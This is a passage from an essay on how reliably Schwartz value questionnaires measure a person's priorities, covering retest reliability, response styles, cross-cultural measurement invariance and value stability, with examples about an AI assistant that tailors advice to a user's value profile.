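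Alpha can also be high because some items nearly repeat each other, which raises it without covering more of the value. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that, in several groups, two of the three items on power through resources (having the power that money can bring, and being wealthy) correlated more strongly than the theory's model predicted. A low alpha, meanwhile, may partly reflect the breadth of the value. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility borders on two different motives, so any short scale for it will be unreliable, though it may still help predict attitudes and behaviour. Even if alpha is low, people could in principle give the same answers to three such varied items every week.

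Test–retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, reflects temporary influences on their answers, such as a recent quarrel. If the interval is too short, people remember their answers, and if it is too long, their values may change. Two weeks is a common compromise. According to *Reliability*, researchers rarely do these retests.

The available figures over short periods come from different instruments. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites an average retest correlation of 0.65 for the Schwartz Value Survey, an older test that uses abstract terms, and 0.64 from another study of the ten basic values, but gives no intervals for either. The paper's own four-dimension scale had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 when 184 people repeated it after five weeks. In *Personal values in adolescence and their associations with metabolic biomarkers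 in adulthood*, adults in Japan rated how important various goals had been to them at 15 or 16. Most of the single-item ratings correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 over a month, but the correlation for "cherishing familiar people" was only 0.37.

The Japanese figures are weak evidence about the PVQ-RR, since they concern memories and single questions. Still, the low result is for a goal similar to caring for close people, the top value in Maya's profile. The correlation may be low because nearly everyone rates that goal highly. When people hardly differ, even small changes in their answers can produce a low correlation. If the PVQ-RR's retest reliability were about 0.65, the standard error in the worked example would rise from 0.44 to 0.47, and the necessary gap from 1.2 to 1.3 points. Scores therefore look only slightly less precise when judged by the retest figures than by alpha.

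### Habits of answering

Repeating a test averages out random error, which varies from one sitting to the next, but not a response style, which is a habit of answering that stays with the person. A response style can even make a scale look more reliable, because someone who always flatters herself answers consistently. In classical test theory, that consistent flattery is part of her true score.

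Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. If this tendency adds half a point to every rating a user gives, centring removes the effect completely, because her average also rises by half a point. But centring removes only a shift that is the same for every item. If the tendency raises all her most important values to 6, the top of the scale, no subtraction can recover the differences between them.

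Other people avoid the ends of the scale. A user with exactly Maya's priorities might give ratings that stray only half as far from her own average as Maya's do from hers. Her centred score for caring would then be +0.67 instead of +1.33, and her score for power through resources −1.00 instead of −2.00. The order is the same, so a system that just takes the top two products would choose the same targets. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh's full-profile prompt used cut-offs to turn each score into a label, from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority", so cautious ratings could make her priorities look weaker than they are.

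Self-flattery is harder to deal with because it affects values unequally. Most people would rather seem kind than greedy. If Maya nudges her caring ratings up and her wealth ratings down, centring leaves both distortions in her scores. The PVQ's wording may reduce the temptation somewhat. It asks how much the described person is like Maya, not how much she is like that person. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that the reverse comparison could draw attention to her self-image. In their 49 groups, the median group average was +0.79 for caring and −1.33 for power through resources. Those figures probably largely reflect real priorities, but self-reports alone cannot show how much of the difference is flattery.

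Centring subtracts Maya's overall average of 4.33, so it also removes any sign of how strongly she holds her values in general. Keeping that average alongside the profile wouldn't solve this, because it reflects both how much she cares and how she uses the scale, and nobody can separate the two from the average alone.

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the main defence of relative scores, which is that most actions serve some values and work against others. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity but conflict with hedonism and stimulation, so the balance between these values guides the choice. This argument works well when Maya has to choose between a job and her father, but poorly when the assistant has to judge whether a question touches something she cares about deeply or is a practical matter on which she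 just wants the cheaper option.

### More questions, or different ones

A longer questionnaire is the obvious way to reduce random error. Schwartz and Cieciuch compare average alphas for the ten original values across four instruments: 0.57 for the 21-item PVQ in the European Social Survey, 0.61 for the Schwartz Value Survey, 0.64 for the 40-item PVQ and 0.76 for the PVQ-RR. Among the three PVQ versions, the longer ones had higher alphas, but length does not explain all of the differences because the wording and samples also varied.

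Very short scales can be almost completely unreliable. *From Human Needs to Value-Driven Preferences*, a study of food consumers, used two items for most values and reported an alpha of 0.07 for conformity and 0.01 for tradition. The original definition of tradition includes both humility and respect for custom, so two items can easily measure different parts of it. An assistant that used a questionnaire this short to save its users five minutes would get almost no reliable information about some of their values.

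Lengthening the PVQ-RR enough for decisions about individuals would be expensive. The Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to project the effect of adding items, gives

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where *r* is the present reliability and *k* is how many times longer the scale becomes. Raising 0.70 to 0.90 takes about four times as many items, or 12 for each value and 228 in all. At the pace at which most people now answer, that is between 16 and 32 minutes. Reaching 0.95 takes about 25 items per value, or 475 in all. The formula also assumes that the new items are as good as the old ones and that nobody gets bored, which is unlikely by item 300.

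Adaptive testing would use questions more efficiently. A computer chooses each question based on earlier answers and stops once a score is precise enough for its purpose. It could stop asking Maya about wealth early and ask more about achievement and personal security, whose order depends on a single tick. This requires many tested questions for each value, and the PVQ-RR has only three per value.

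Forced-choice questions make people choose between values instead of rating each one. Without a rating scale, people's habits of agreeing with items and avoiding the ends of the scale largely disappear. People can still choose the answer that makes them look better, unless the options are equally flattering. Forced choices also don't show how much a person cares about the values overall, because a higher score for one value means a lower score for others. In the simplest version, people rank the whole list, but this forces them to order values they may care about equally.

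Best–worst scaling is a gentler kind of forced choice. People see a few values at a time and pick the most and the least important. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, compared it with ranking on Schwartz's ten values. In their best–worst task, people went through 11 sets of five or six values. Each value appeared six times, and its score was

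(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) ÷ 6

One group of 101 people ranked the ten values twice within minutes, and another group of 100 did the best–worst task twice. Liang and colleagues then compared each person's two orders using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. A retest correlation shows whether people keep their places relative to one another on a single value. Tau suits the assistant's problem better because it shows whether one person's values, such as Maya's, stay in the same order.

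Average agreement (tau) was 0.69 for best–worst scaling and 0.47 for ranking. A tau of 0.47 means that about 12 of the 45 possible pairs of values swapped places within a few minutes, though nothing in the person's life had changed. The middle of the list was the least stable, with the value in sixth place changing for 81% of people, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last. The top and bottom of a ranking are therefore more reliable guides for an assistant than the middle, though even first place is uncertain.

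Wording affected agreement more than the method did. Some participants saw abstract labels such as "benevolence" on one occasion and examples such as "helpful, honest, forgiving" on the other. In the best–worst task, agreement between the two occasions was 0.82 when the wording stayed the same and 0.41 when it changed. In the ranking task, it was 0.55 and 0.31. Participants evidently understood the labels and the examples differently. A developer who rewrites the items to sound friendlier in a chat window may therefore get a noticeably different profile from the same user.

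The experiment is good evidence for best–worst scaling over ranking, but it did not test either against PVQ ratings. Some of the advantage may come from asking more, since people judged each value six times instead of placing it once. Best–worst scaling took 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for ranking. It also allows ties. The ten values typically fell into about seven distinct scores, so an assistant could identify two values between which a person had shown no preference and ask her about them, instead of relying on an order forced by the format.

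### Falling back on four broad scores

A defender of the existing questionnaire can reply that nobody has to use all 19 scores. The scores for the four broad values are much more reliable. Their alphas averaged 0.84 in Schwartz and Cieciuch's study and exceeded 0.70 in every group. They ranged from 0.83 to 0.90 in Wang and colleagues' Chinese sample and from 0.81 to 0.90 among the 200 young Poles in Chmiel and Kroplewski's study. These broad scores lose only some reliability even when the questionnaire is much shorter. *The Complexities of “Minding the Gap”* used just one randomly chosen item for each of the 19 values, and the scores for self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation still had alphas of 0.81, 0.74 and 0.78.

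This is an advantage, and a cautious developer would probably start with the broad scores. But much of the improvement comes from having more items, not from having items that are closer in meaning. Three items reach an alpha of 0.70 if they correlate with one another at about 0.44 on average. Eighteen items, the number in Schwartz and Cieciuch's self-transcendence score, reach 0.84 with an average correlation of only 0.23. A broad score can therefore be quite precise even if it averages things that a particular user regards very differently.

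Maya is such a user. Her self-enhancement score would average achievement, at 0.00, with power through resources, at −2.00, and with power over people. She would seem to have little interest in getting ahead, although she rates achievement at her own average. Her self-transcendence score would combine caring for close people with tolerance and protecting nature. This would give the assistant stronger evidence that she cares about others, but would no longer show whether that meant her father or the environment.

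## Whether scores mean the same thing across cultures

All the standard errors so far depend on the assumption that the questionnaire works the same way for everyone, which may be false. One item in an earlier version describes a man who thinks it is important to follow the customs of his family or a religion. Where nearly everyone keeps some religious customs, people may agree with this mostly out of politeness, while in a secular city only devout people may agree. Two users who care equally about tradition would then get different scores. Adding similar items would not fix this, because they could be biased in the same way.

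### The factor model

Psychologists usually describe the relation between a rating and the value behind it with an equation:

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here *x* is a person's rating of an item, from 1 to 6. ξ (xi) is how important the value really is to her, which nobody can observe directly. λ (lambda), the loading, is how many points the expected rating rises when ξ rises by one unit. τ (tau), the intercept, is the expected rating when ξ is zero. ε (epsilon) is everything else that affects the rating, such as her mood or a misread word. Since ξ has no natural unit or zero point, researchers choose them, for example by setting its average in one country to 0 and its standard deviation there to 1.

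Each item has its own τ and λ, and both can differ between groups. Suppose λ for a tradition item is 1 in Warsaw and in Manila, but τ is 4.0 in Warsaw and 4.5 in Manila. Two people with a ξ of zero, one in each city, would give average ratings of 4.0 and 4.5, so the one in Manila would look more traditional. Now suppose τ is 4.0 in both cities, but λ is 1 in Warsaw and 0.5 in Manila. Two people with a ξ of 1 would average 5.0 and 4.5, so the one in Manila would look less traditional.

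Measurement invariance has three levels, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which value | The general structure of the values |
| Metric | Also the loadings (λ) | How values relate to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts (τ) | Average scores |

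The usual test is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the equation to all the groups at once. Researchers first require only that the same items belong to the same values in every group, which is called the configural level. Then they force the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts. Each restriction tends to worsen the model's fit, and invariance fails if the fit drops too far. The most common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect model and lower for worse ones. Many researchers want a CFI of at least 0.90 at the configural level and a drop of no more than 0.01 at each further step. They also look at the RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.08.

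These tests have a blind spot that matters a good deal for an assistant. They work by finding items that are out of step with the others. If people in one country really value tradition more, their ratings on all three tradition items should be higher. If only one item is higher, its intercept probably differs. But suppose that in Manila all three items run half a point high among people who care no more about tradition than people in Warsaw do. With a loading of 1 for each item,

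(τ + 0.5) + ξ = τ + (ξ + 0.5)

Biased items (the left side) and more traditional people (the right side) produce identical data. The software attributes the half point to ξ, and the scale passes the scalar test. Similarly, if all three loadings are half as large in Manila, the software estimates that people there differ less from one another on tradition. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out a problem, though failing it is evidence of one. Accordingly, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, call their statistical conditions necessary for equal meaning and suggest that researchers also interview people about how they understand the items.

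### Tests in Europe

The European Social Survey uses the PVQ-21, which has two items for each of ten values, plus a third for universalism. Davidov and colleagues analysed the answers of 39,596 people in 20 countries. Even within single countries, they could distinguish only five to eight of the ten values. For the joint analysis, they merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, which left seven. An assistant relying on those seven could not distinguish a user who wants to look after her father from one who mainly cares about strangers and the environment.

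The seven-value model reached a CFI of 0.91 after four items were allowed to count towards a second value. Forcing the loadings to be equal across groups barely changed the fit, so metric invariance held. Forcing the intercepts to be equal too lowered the CFI to 0.82, so scalar invariance was rejected.

They also rejected a model in which the strength of the relationships between values was the same in every country. The order of values around Schwartz's circle may be the same everywhere, but some values seem to oppose each other more strongly in some societies than in others. If an assistant assumes that someone who loves excitement will readily give up security, its guess may therefore be more accurate in one country than in another.

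Average scores may still be comparable between particular countries. Some methodologists accept partial invariance, where at least two items per value have equal loadings and intercepts across countries and the rest may differ. Davidov and colleagues achieved an acceptable fit for Denmark and Spain by letting the intercepts of five items differ. This let them conclude that Spaniards gave security 0.91 points more importance than Danes did, and that Danes gave hedonism 0.40 points more than Spaniards did. Only five of the seven values were comparable between Belgium and Spain.

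Longer scales reach partial invariance more easily because they offer more chances to find two items that match across groups. *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (Cieciuch and Davidov, 2012) found that the 40-item version did better than the 21-item version in German and Polish samples, reaching scalar invariance for every value except stimulation.

Partial invariance helps researchers more than it helps an assistant. A researcher can estimate averages from the factor model, which lets the mismatched items have different intercepts. Davidov and colleagues recommend this over averaging the raw ratings. But an ordinary PVQ score, such as any of Maya's, gives a mismatched item the same weight as the others.

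### Exact and approximate equality

An exact test is strict because it requires translated sentences to have identical intercepts. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) tried a more lenient method on an early 57-item version of the questionnaire, after dropping nine weak items. They used answers from 3,011 people in Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland.

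Exact tests of the same data had already found scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values, though for some it was only partial or did not hold in every country. Scalar invariance failed in all eight countries for achievement, face, tradition, humility, being dependable, following rules and not upsetting others. Four of these seven values belong to the conservation group, so an assistant would have particular trouble comparing how cautious or conventional users from different countries are.

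The approximate test allows the intercepts and loadings to vary slightly between countries. It treats each difference as random, with a mean of zero and a variance set here to 0.01. The standard deviation is then 0.1, so about 95% of the differences should be smaller than 0.2. Sixteen values passed with this setting. Stimulation, achievement and humility failed, but passed when Cieciuch and colleagues raised the variance to 0.02.

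If the intercepts vary this little, cultural bias is a minor problem for an individual user. Independent shifts in three items, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, would typically move their average by about 0.06 points, whereas random error gives that average a standard error of 0.44. But the conclusion depends on how much variation the test permits, and Cieciuch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how much variation is too much. They also used convenience samples of students, who may differ less between countries than the general population does. Like the exact test, this test cannot detect a shift shared by all three items.

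The approximate method gave mixed results in the European Social Survey, which uses random samples of each country's population. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the answers of 274,447 people in 15 countries over six rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost all rounds, but self-transcendence and conservation passed only across some of the countries. Maya's wish to care for her father falls under self-transcendence, so even a developer who used only the four broad scores would have to check which countries' scores can be compared.

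Comparisons over time within one country look safer. *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) found both metric and scalar invariance between the 2002–3 and 2004–5 rounds in each of 19 countries. The items worked in much the same way two years apart, so average scores are a problem mainly when comparing one population with another.

### Tests on six continents

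The largest test of the current PVQ-RR is Schwartz and Cieciuch's study of 49 cultural groups. They analysed each of the four broad value groups separately, because opposing values complicate a single model. The table gives the CFI at each level.

| Values tested | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
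| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

The first three groups of values passed the metric test, although the drop for openness to change was right at the limit. All four failed the scalar test, with CFI falling by 0.068 to 0.120 when the criterion allowed 0.01. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected this with so many groups, and they declined to publish norms because comparing average scores would be misleading. They did not test for partial scalar invariance, but they think some sets of countries may well pass.

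Self-enhancement did worst, failing even the configural test because its RMSEA was 0.088. The values fitted the theory well on all three of the study's criteria in only 22 of the 49 groups. Allowing two pairs of similarly worded items to correlate more strongly brought the scale close to metric invariance. The fit was poorest in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and generally better in more developed countries.

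Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where people lack money and security, they may distinguish less between achievement, wealth and power over others, since all three help them get by. If so, "wants to be rich" could be a poor description of a user in Accra who rates the wealth items highly. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's assistant was also worst at matching people who prized achievement or power. Users with those values could therefore get worse service both because the questionnaire measures their values poorly and because the model matches them poorly.

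It is hard to say how much of the scalar failure is due to culture, because researchers in each place recruited their own participants, whose average age ranged from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa. Wang and colleagues' Chinese study tested the four broad value groups by gender and by age. The CFI fell by no more than 0.002 at the scalar step between men and women, so their average scores were comparable. It fell by 0.024 to 0.032 across seven age groups from 11 to 60, well beyond the limit. People of different ages in one country may therefore use the scale differently, and a comparison between Costa Rican students and middle-aged South Africans mixes age with culture.

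Some items may also measure something different in China. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with being dependable next to caring for close people. In Wang and colleagues' data, being dependable was across the circle from caring, between self-enhancement and conservation. They suggest that in China trustworthiness is both a duty and a condition of success. A Chinese user may rate the dependability items highly because she wants to rise at work, but the standard scoring would count this towards self-transcendence.

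A shared language does not guarantee equal intercepts either. In *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values* (2019), Lebedeva, Schwartz and colleagues gave a Russian version of the 57-item questionnaire to 1,020 people in Central Russia, which is urban and mostly Orthodox, and 1,026 in the North Caucasus, which is more rural and mostly Muslim. They tested each of the 19 values separately and found metric invariance for all except humility, for which the calculation did not produce a result. Scalar invariance, which also requires equal intercepts, failed for freedom of thought, stimulation, achievement and the universalism values.

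Tradition passed easily, although it had failed in all eight countries of the 2014 study and the two regions differ greatly in religion. Translation may partly explain the difference, because everyone in Russia read the same sentences, but comparing two groups is also an easier test than comparing eight.

The other instruments that come up in work on AI and values have similar problems. Based on large international tests, some researchers advise against comparing countries' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire or on an index of support for personal freedom and equality built from World Values Survey questions.

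### How much do failed tests matter?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that a main cause of failed invariance tests is the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points. On a six-point scale, a group with an average of 3.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 2.5, but a group with an average of 5.8 cannot have one above about 1. Ratings crowded near the top have little room to vary together, so the items correlate less strongly and their loadings look different, even if both groups understood every word in the same way. Welzel and colleagues conclude that a failed test does not prove that the groups understood the questions differently.

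They also judge a scale by different standards. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objected to treating agreement among a scale's items as the main criterion of quality. He complained that this criterion leads scholars to throw out measures that have strong and meaningful links with what they should predict.

Part of this disagreement is about what a score is. In the factor model, which is reflective, a person's concern for tradition causes her answers to all three tradition items, so those answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the items define the thing being measured. For example, bread and shampoo both count towards the price of a shopping basket, whether or not their prices rise together. If value scores are formative, weak or uneven correlations between items are not a serious problem.

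In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason to treat value scores as formative, and ignore how hard this makes it to validate a scale. They add that versions of factor analysis designed for ordered categories can handle ratings bunched near the end of a scale. They also argue that links with other variables cannot replace invariance tests. If a score means different things in different countries, its correlation with, say, religiosity may differ between them for that reason alone. Welzel and colleagues respond in *Against the Mainstream* that they have shown, with a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration, that non-invariance is an artefact of differences in group averages.

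Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test does not show why it failed. The ceiling problem is relevant to the PVQ, where people rate some values very highly, but it does not fit the results from the 49 groups especially well. A ceiling should disturb the loadings as well as the intercepts, yet most loadings were close to equal and the failures came overwhelmingly at the scalar step.

The reason scores aren't comparable matters less for an assistant than for a sociologist. If one group's scores bunch at the top of the scale, two users in that group may both tick 6 even though one cares much more than the other. The assistant would treat them alike, even if both had understood the item perfectly. Correlations with other variables don't help much either. They may show that a score is useful for describing populations, but Maya's assistant has to get the order of her own values roughly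 right.

### What centring leaves behind

A developer could object that an assistant compares Maya's values only with one another, not across countries, and that centring seems designed for this. Schwartz and Cieciuch themselves say that metric invariance is enough to compare value hierarchies across cultures.

Centring removes a tendency to rate everything higher, but it does very little about a difference that affects one value. Suppose that the three tradition items each run 0.5 points higher in one culture among people to whom tradition is equally important. A user's raw tradition score rises by 0.5. Her overall average covers 57 items, so it rises by only

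(3 × 0.5) ÷ 57 = 0.026

Her centred tradition score is therefore still too high by 0.5 − 0.026, or 0.47. Centring has removed one nineteenth of the bias from that score and made each of her other 18 scores 0.026 too low.

If only one of the three items is biased upward by 0.5 points, the raw score rises by 0.17, and 0.16 of that remains after centring. A developer could probably tolerate a bias of that size.

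A bias of 0.47 can easily change the advice. Suppose two users have the same true priorities, +1.33 for caring for close people, +0.67 for freedom of action and +0.33 for tradition, and both ask about a decision that fully involves all three. Under Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule, the assistant would target caring and freedom of action for the first user. The second user comes from the culture where people give the tradition items inflated ratings, so she scores about +0.80 on tradition and +0.64 on freedom, and the assistant would target caring and tradition. It would encourage the first user to live her own life and the second to respect her family's customs.

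Random error could cause the same mistake, but in either direction. If tradition and freedom of action were equally important to a group of users, random error alone would put tradition first for half of them. With the half-point bias and a standard error of 0.62 for the difference between two scores, tradition would come first for about 79% of those in the affected culture. Adding enough items with the same bias would make tradition come first for nearly everyone in that culture, because the random error would shrink but the bias would not.

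The half point is an invented figure, and no study here measures how large such a shared shift is. But half a point is not large compared with the differences researchers observe. In the 49 groups, the middle half of the group averages for tradition ranged from −0.94 to −0.33, a spread of 0.61. A bias of 0.47 could account for much of the difference between a fairly secular country and a fairly traditional one, and without comparable intercepts nobody can say how much of that difference is real.

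This is also why metric invariance is not enough to compare hierarchies. The median group in Schwartz and Cieciuch's study ranked caring for close people first (+0.79) and societal security seventh (+0.32). If the three societal security items had intercepts half a point higher, societal security would score about +0.80 and caring about +0.77, which would put societal security first. It did rank first in Wang and colleagues' sample, and they attribute this to patriotism and a cultural concern for social order. They may well be right, but higher intercepts could produce the same ranking.

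Even one person's ranking depends on the intercepts, because some items are easier to agree with than others. In the early version tested in eight countries, one item described a man whose personal security was "extremely important" to him, while another described enjoying life's pleasures only as important. A user who cared equally about both might give the first a lower rating because of the word "extremely". A developer could correct for this with a single adjustment if everyone reacted to the wording in the same way, but would need a separate adjustment for each culture if reactions vary between cultures.

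### One rule for every user

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system applies the same formula to every profile, so it treats a point on the tradition scale as the same amount of tradition for everybody. That assumes equal loadings across cultures as well as equal intercepts. Suppose the true importance of tradition to a user is 1.0 and that of freedom of action is 0.7, where one unit raises ratings by one point in the culture where the developer tested the system. Tradition should then rank first. But if the tradition items have loadings of only 0.5 in her culture, her scores would be roughly 0.5 and 0.7, and freedom of action would rank first.

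Unlike the error from a difference in intercepts, the error from a weaker loading grows with the strength of the value. It would barely affect the score of someone with average views on tradition, but it would understate the scores of the most devout by the largest amount. Fewer people would also reach a cut-off such as the one for the label "Strongly prioritizes" in the full-profile prompt.

Differences in loadings are a smaller worry than differences in intercepts, except for achievement and power, because the PVQ-RR has a much better record on loadings. The metric test can still miss a case in which all three loadings for a value shrink together. Also, a developer who learns the rule from data on which answers suit people with which scores builds those people's intercepts and loadings into the assistant. All the profiles in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment came from US respondents. Cultures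 may also differ in how values translate into action, in which case even perfectly comparable scores would not justify using one rule for all of them.

### Why national corrections fall short

The obvious remedy is to correct for nationality, either by subtracting the national average from each score or by estimating and removing the bias in each country.

Subtracting averages removes real differences along with the bias. If ratings on tradition are 0.5 points higher in one country than in another, and half of that difference is real, the correction makes the first country's people look 0.25 points less traditional than they are. Estimating the bias separately would be better, but the factor model can't detect a shift shared by all three items. Researchers would need outside evidence, such as interviews, for each language and population.

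A national correction also fits some citizens badly. Lebedeva and colleagues found different intercepts for several values in two regions of Russia, so a single Russian correction for achievement would average the two, weighted toward whichever region had more people in the sample. Schwartz and Cieciuch treated Israeli Arabs and Israeli Jews as separate cultural groups, and did the same with French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a Chinese teenager and her grandmother may also need different corrections.

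For migrants, the choice of which group's correction to apply is close to arbitrary. Suppose a woman grew up in Manila, has lived in Warsaw for 20 years and fills in the questionnaire in English. A developer could correct her scores by birthplace, residence or language, and each would give a different profile. If the Filipino correction takes half a point off each tradition item but she now answers as people in Warsaw do, her centred score ends up 0.47 points too low, an error as large as the one the correction was meant to remove.

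She may also resent being judged by her origins, which a questionnaire was supposed to avoid. With a national correction, two people who give identical answers to all 57 items could get different advice because they come from different countries.

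## How stable a person's values are

Even an accurate, unbiased score describes a user only at the time she took the test. Maya took it in January, and she asks about the job in November, after her father's fall. Psychologists usually describe adults' values as fairly stable, but "stable" has several meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Three kinds of stability

Average stability means that a population's mean score on a value stays the same. Rank-order stability means that people keep their places relative to one another on a value. Researchers measure it by correlating people's scores at two times. Profile stability means that one person's values stay in the same order of importance.

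Averages can stay the same while individuals change a lot. If one user's tradition score rises by a point and another's falls by a point, the average doesn't move. People's rank order on each value can also stay the same while their own priorities change. Suppose that over some years everyone's personal security score rises by 0.6 and everyone's freedom of action score falls by 0.6. Everyone keeps the same rank on both values, so the correlation between earlier and later scores is 1 for each. But Maya's freedom of action score has fallen from +0.67 to +0.07 and her personal security score has risen from +0.33 to +0.93, so an assistant that still put her freedom of action first would be wrong.

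An assistant has to decide which of a person's values comes first, so profile stability matters most for it. But most panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, report only group averages and how people rank relative to one another on each value.

### What the panels found

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020. In seven waves, the participants rated 36 items from an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. The researchers turned these ratings into centred scores for nine of Schwartz's ten values. People's scores on a value correlated at 0.53 on average from one wave to the next, and at 0.44 over the whole 12 years.

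Profile stability can be measured by correlating the order of each person's nine values in 2008 with the order in 2020. The median correlation was 0.70 and the mean was 0.61. A quarter of the participants were below 0.47, and at least one person's order had almost completely reversed, which may be due to careless answers. The median overstates stability a little because most people in the sample put benevolence near the top and power and stimulation near the bottom, so even two strangers' profiles would agree to some extent.

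*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46, with a ten-item version of the Schwartz Value Survey every three and a half years. On a scale of 0 to 8, their average score for openness to change was 4.76 at the start, 4.58 after ten years and 4.76 again after 18. Comparing only the first and last averages would miss this dip. It would also miss that many people changed rank within the group, as shown by correlations of only 0.54 to 0.67 between successive waves.

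The other German panel covered 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016. They rated the importance of life goals such as success at work, helping others and having children on a four-point scale. These questions fit Schwartz's theory only loosely. For example, ratings of having children and a happy partnership counted toward conservation, so its rise between people's early twenties and mid-forties may partly reflect their starting families.

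Over shorter periods, the correlations are higher. Vecchione (2022, *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*) gave 187 adults the PVQ-21 in July 2020, when infections were low, and again about 100 days later, at the peak of the second wave. The averages for the four broad values changed little, and the correlations between the two rounds were 0.71 to 0.78. Vecchione also fitted a model that separates change from measurement error, and found that the amount of change differed significantly from person to person. The 44 participants whose finances had worsened during the pandemic tended to put more weight on conservation than before.

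The largest sample with Schwartz's refined values comes from *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024). In 2017 and 2019, 2,875 Australians did a best–worst task on 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus animal welfare. The average correlation between the two years was 0.55 for values and 0.75 for personality traits, which 2,424 of the same people rated.

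### From correlations to decisions

It is hard to see what a correlation of 0.44 means for a decision. Take two users, one of whom scores higher on tradition than the other. If scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the same user still scores higher at the second measurement is

probability of keeping their order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

where *r* is the rank-order correlation and the angle is in radians. The formula works because the difference between two randomly chosen people's scores has the same correlation over time as the scores themselves. The two people keep their order if that difference has the same sign both times. For *r* = 0.44, the arcsine is 0.456, and the probability is 0.5 + 0.145, or 0.645. Tossing a coin would give 0.5. After 12 years, more than one pair of people in three has swapped places.

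| Sample | Questionnaire | Interval | Correlation | Chance that two people keep their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,599 Dutch adults (Leijen and colleagues) | Rokeach items, nine values | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 on average | 68% |
| The same people | The same | 12 years | 0.44 on average | 65% |
| 242 German activists (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | Ten-item Schwartz Value Survey, four broad values | About 3.5 years | 0.48 to 0.69 | 66 to 74% |
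| 7,833 Germans (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | Life goals, four broad values | 2 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.72 | 60 to 76% |
| 187 Italians (Vecchione) | PVQ-21, four broad values | About 100 days | 0.71 to 0.78 | 75 to 78% |
| 2,875 Australians (Lake and colleagues) | Best–worst task, 20 values | 2 years | 0.42 to 0.75 | 64 to 77% |

The same formula works for the order of two values within one person, if people on average find them equally important. Here *r* is the stability of the gap between the two values. In the Dutch sample, self-direction and security had almost the same average in 2008 (0.42 and 0.40). If the gap between them was roughly as stable as the separate scores, about 35% of people would have put them in a different order by 2020. The order of benevolence and power is much less likely to change, because nearly everyone puts benevolence first.

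A wide gap is also more durable than a narrow one. If a gap is *z* standard deviations wide at the first measurement, the chance that it still points the same way at the second is

Φ(z × r ÷ √(1 − r²))

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. With an SD of 0.8 for each value, the gap between two unrelated values has an SD of 1.13. Maya's freedom of action is 0.33 points above her personal security. With *r* at 0.53, a second questionnaire a year or so later would confirm that order only 57% of the time. Her gap of 1.33 between caring for close people and achievement would hold 77% of the time, and probably more often, since most people also put caring first.

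### How much of the change is error

These probabilities include measurement error at both sittings, which lowers the correlation even if nobody has changed. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the reliability of the two measurements:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability at time 1 × reliability at time 2)

In the Dutch panel, self-direction had a 12-year correlation of 0.48 and an alpha of 0.69, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is about 0.70. For the seven Dutch scales with more than one item, the correction raises the average 12-year correlation from 0.45 to 0.65.

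The correction is accurate only if the estimate of reliability is. In Vecchione's study, conservation had alphas of 0.52 and 0.53 but a correlation of 0.77 over the 100 days. Dividing that correlation by the geometric mean of the alphas gives 1.47, but a correlation can't exceed 1. Alpha probably understates the reliability here, because conservation covers things as different as safety, obedience and tradition.

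The spacing of the Dutch waves makes it possible to correct for measurement error without relying on alpha. The correlation between waves averaged 0.54 over one year and 0.525 over three, a much smaller drop than we would expect if people's values drifted steadily. Extending this trend back to a gap of zero gives a correlation of about 0.55, so nearly all of the shortfall from a perfect correlation over these gaps must come from error or from influences that fade within a year. Dividing the 12-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.55 suggests that people's lasting priorities correlate at about 0.80 over 12 years.

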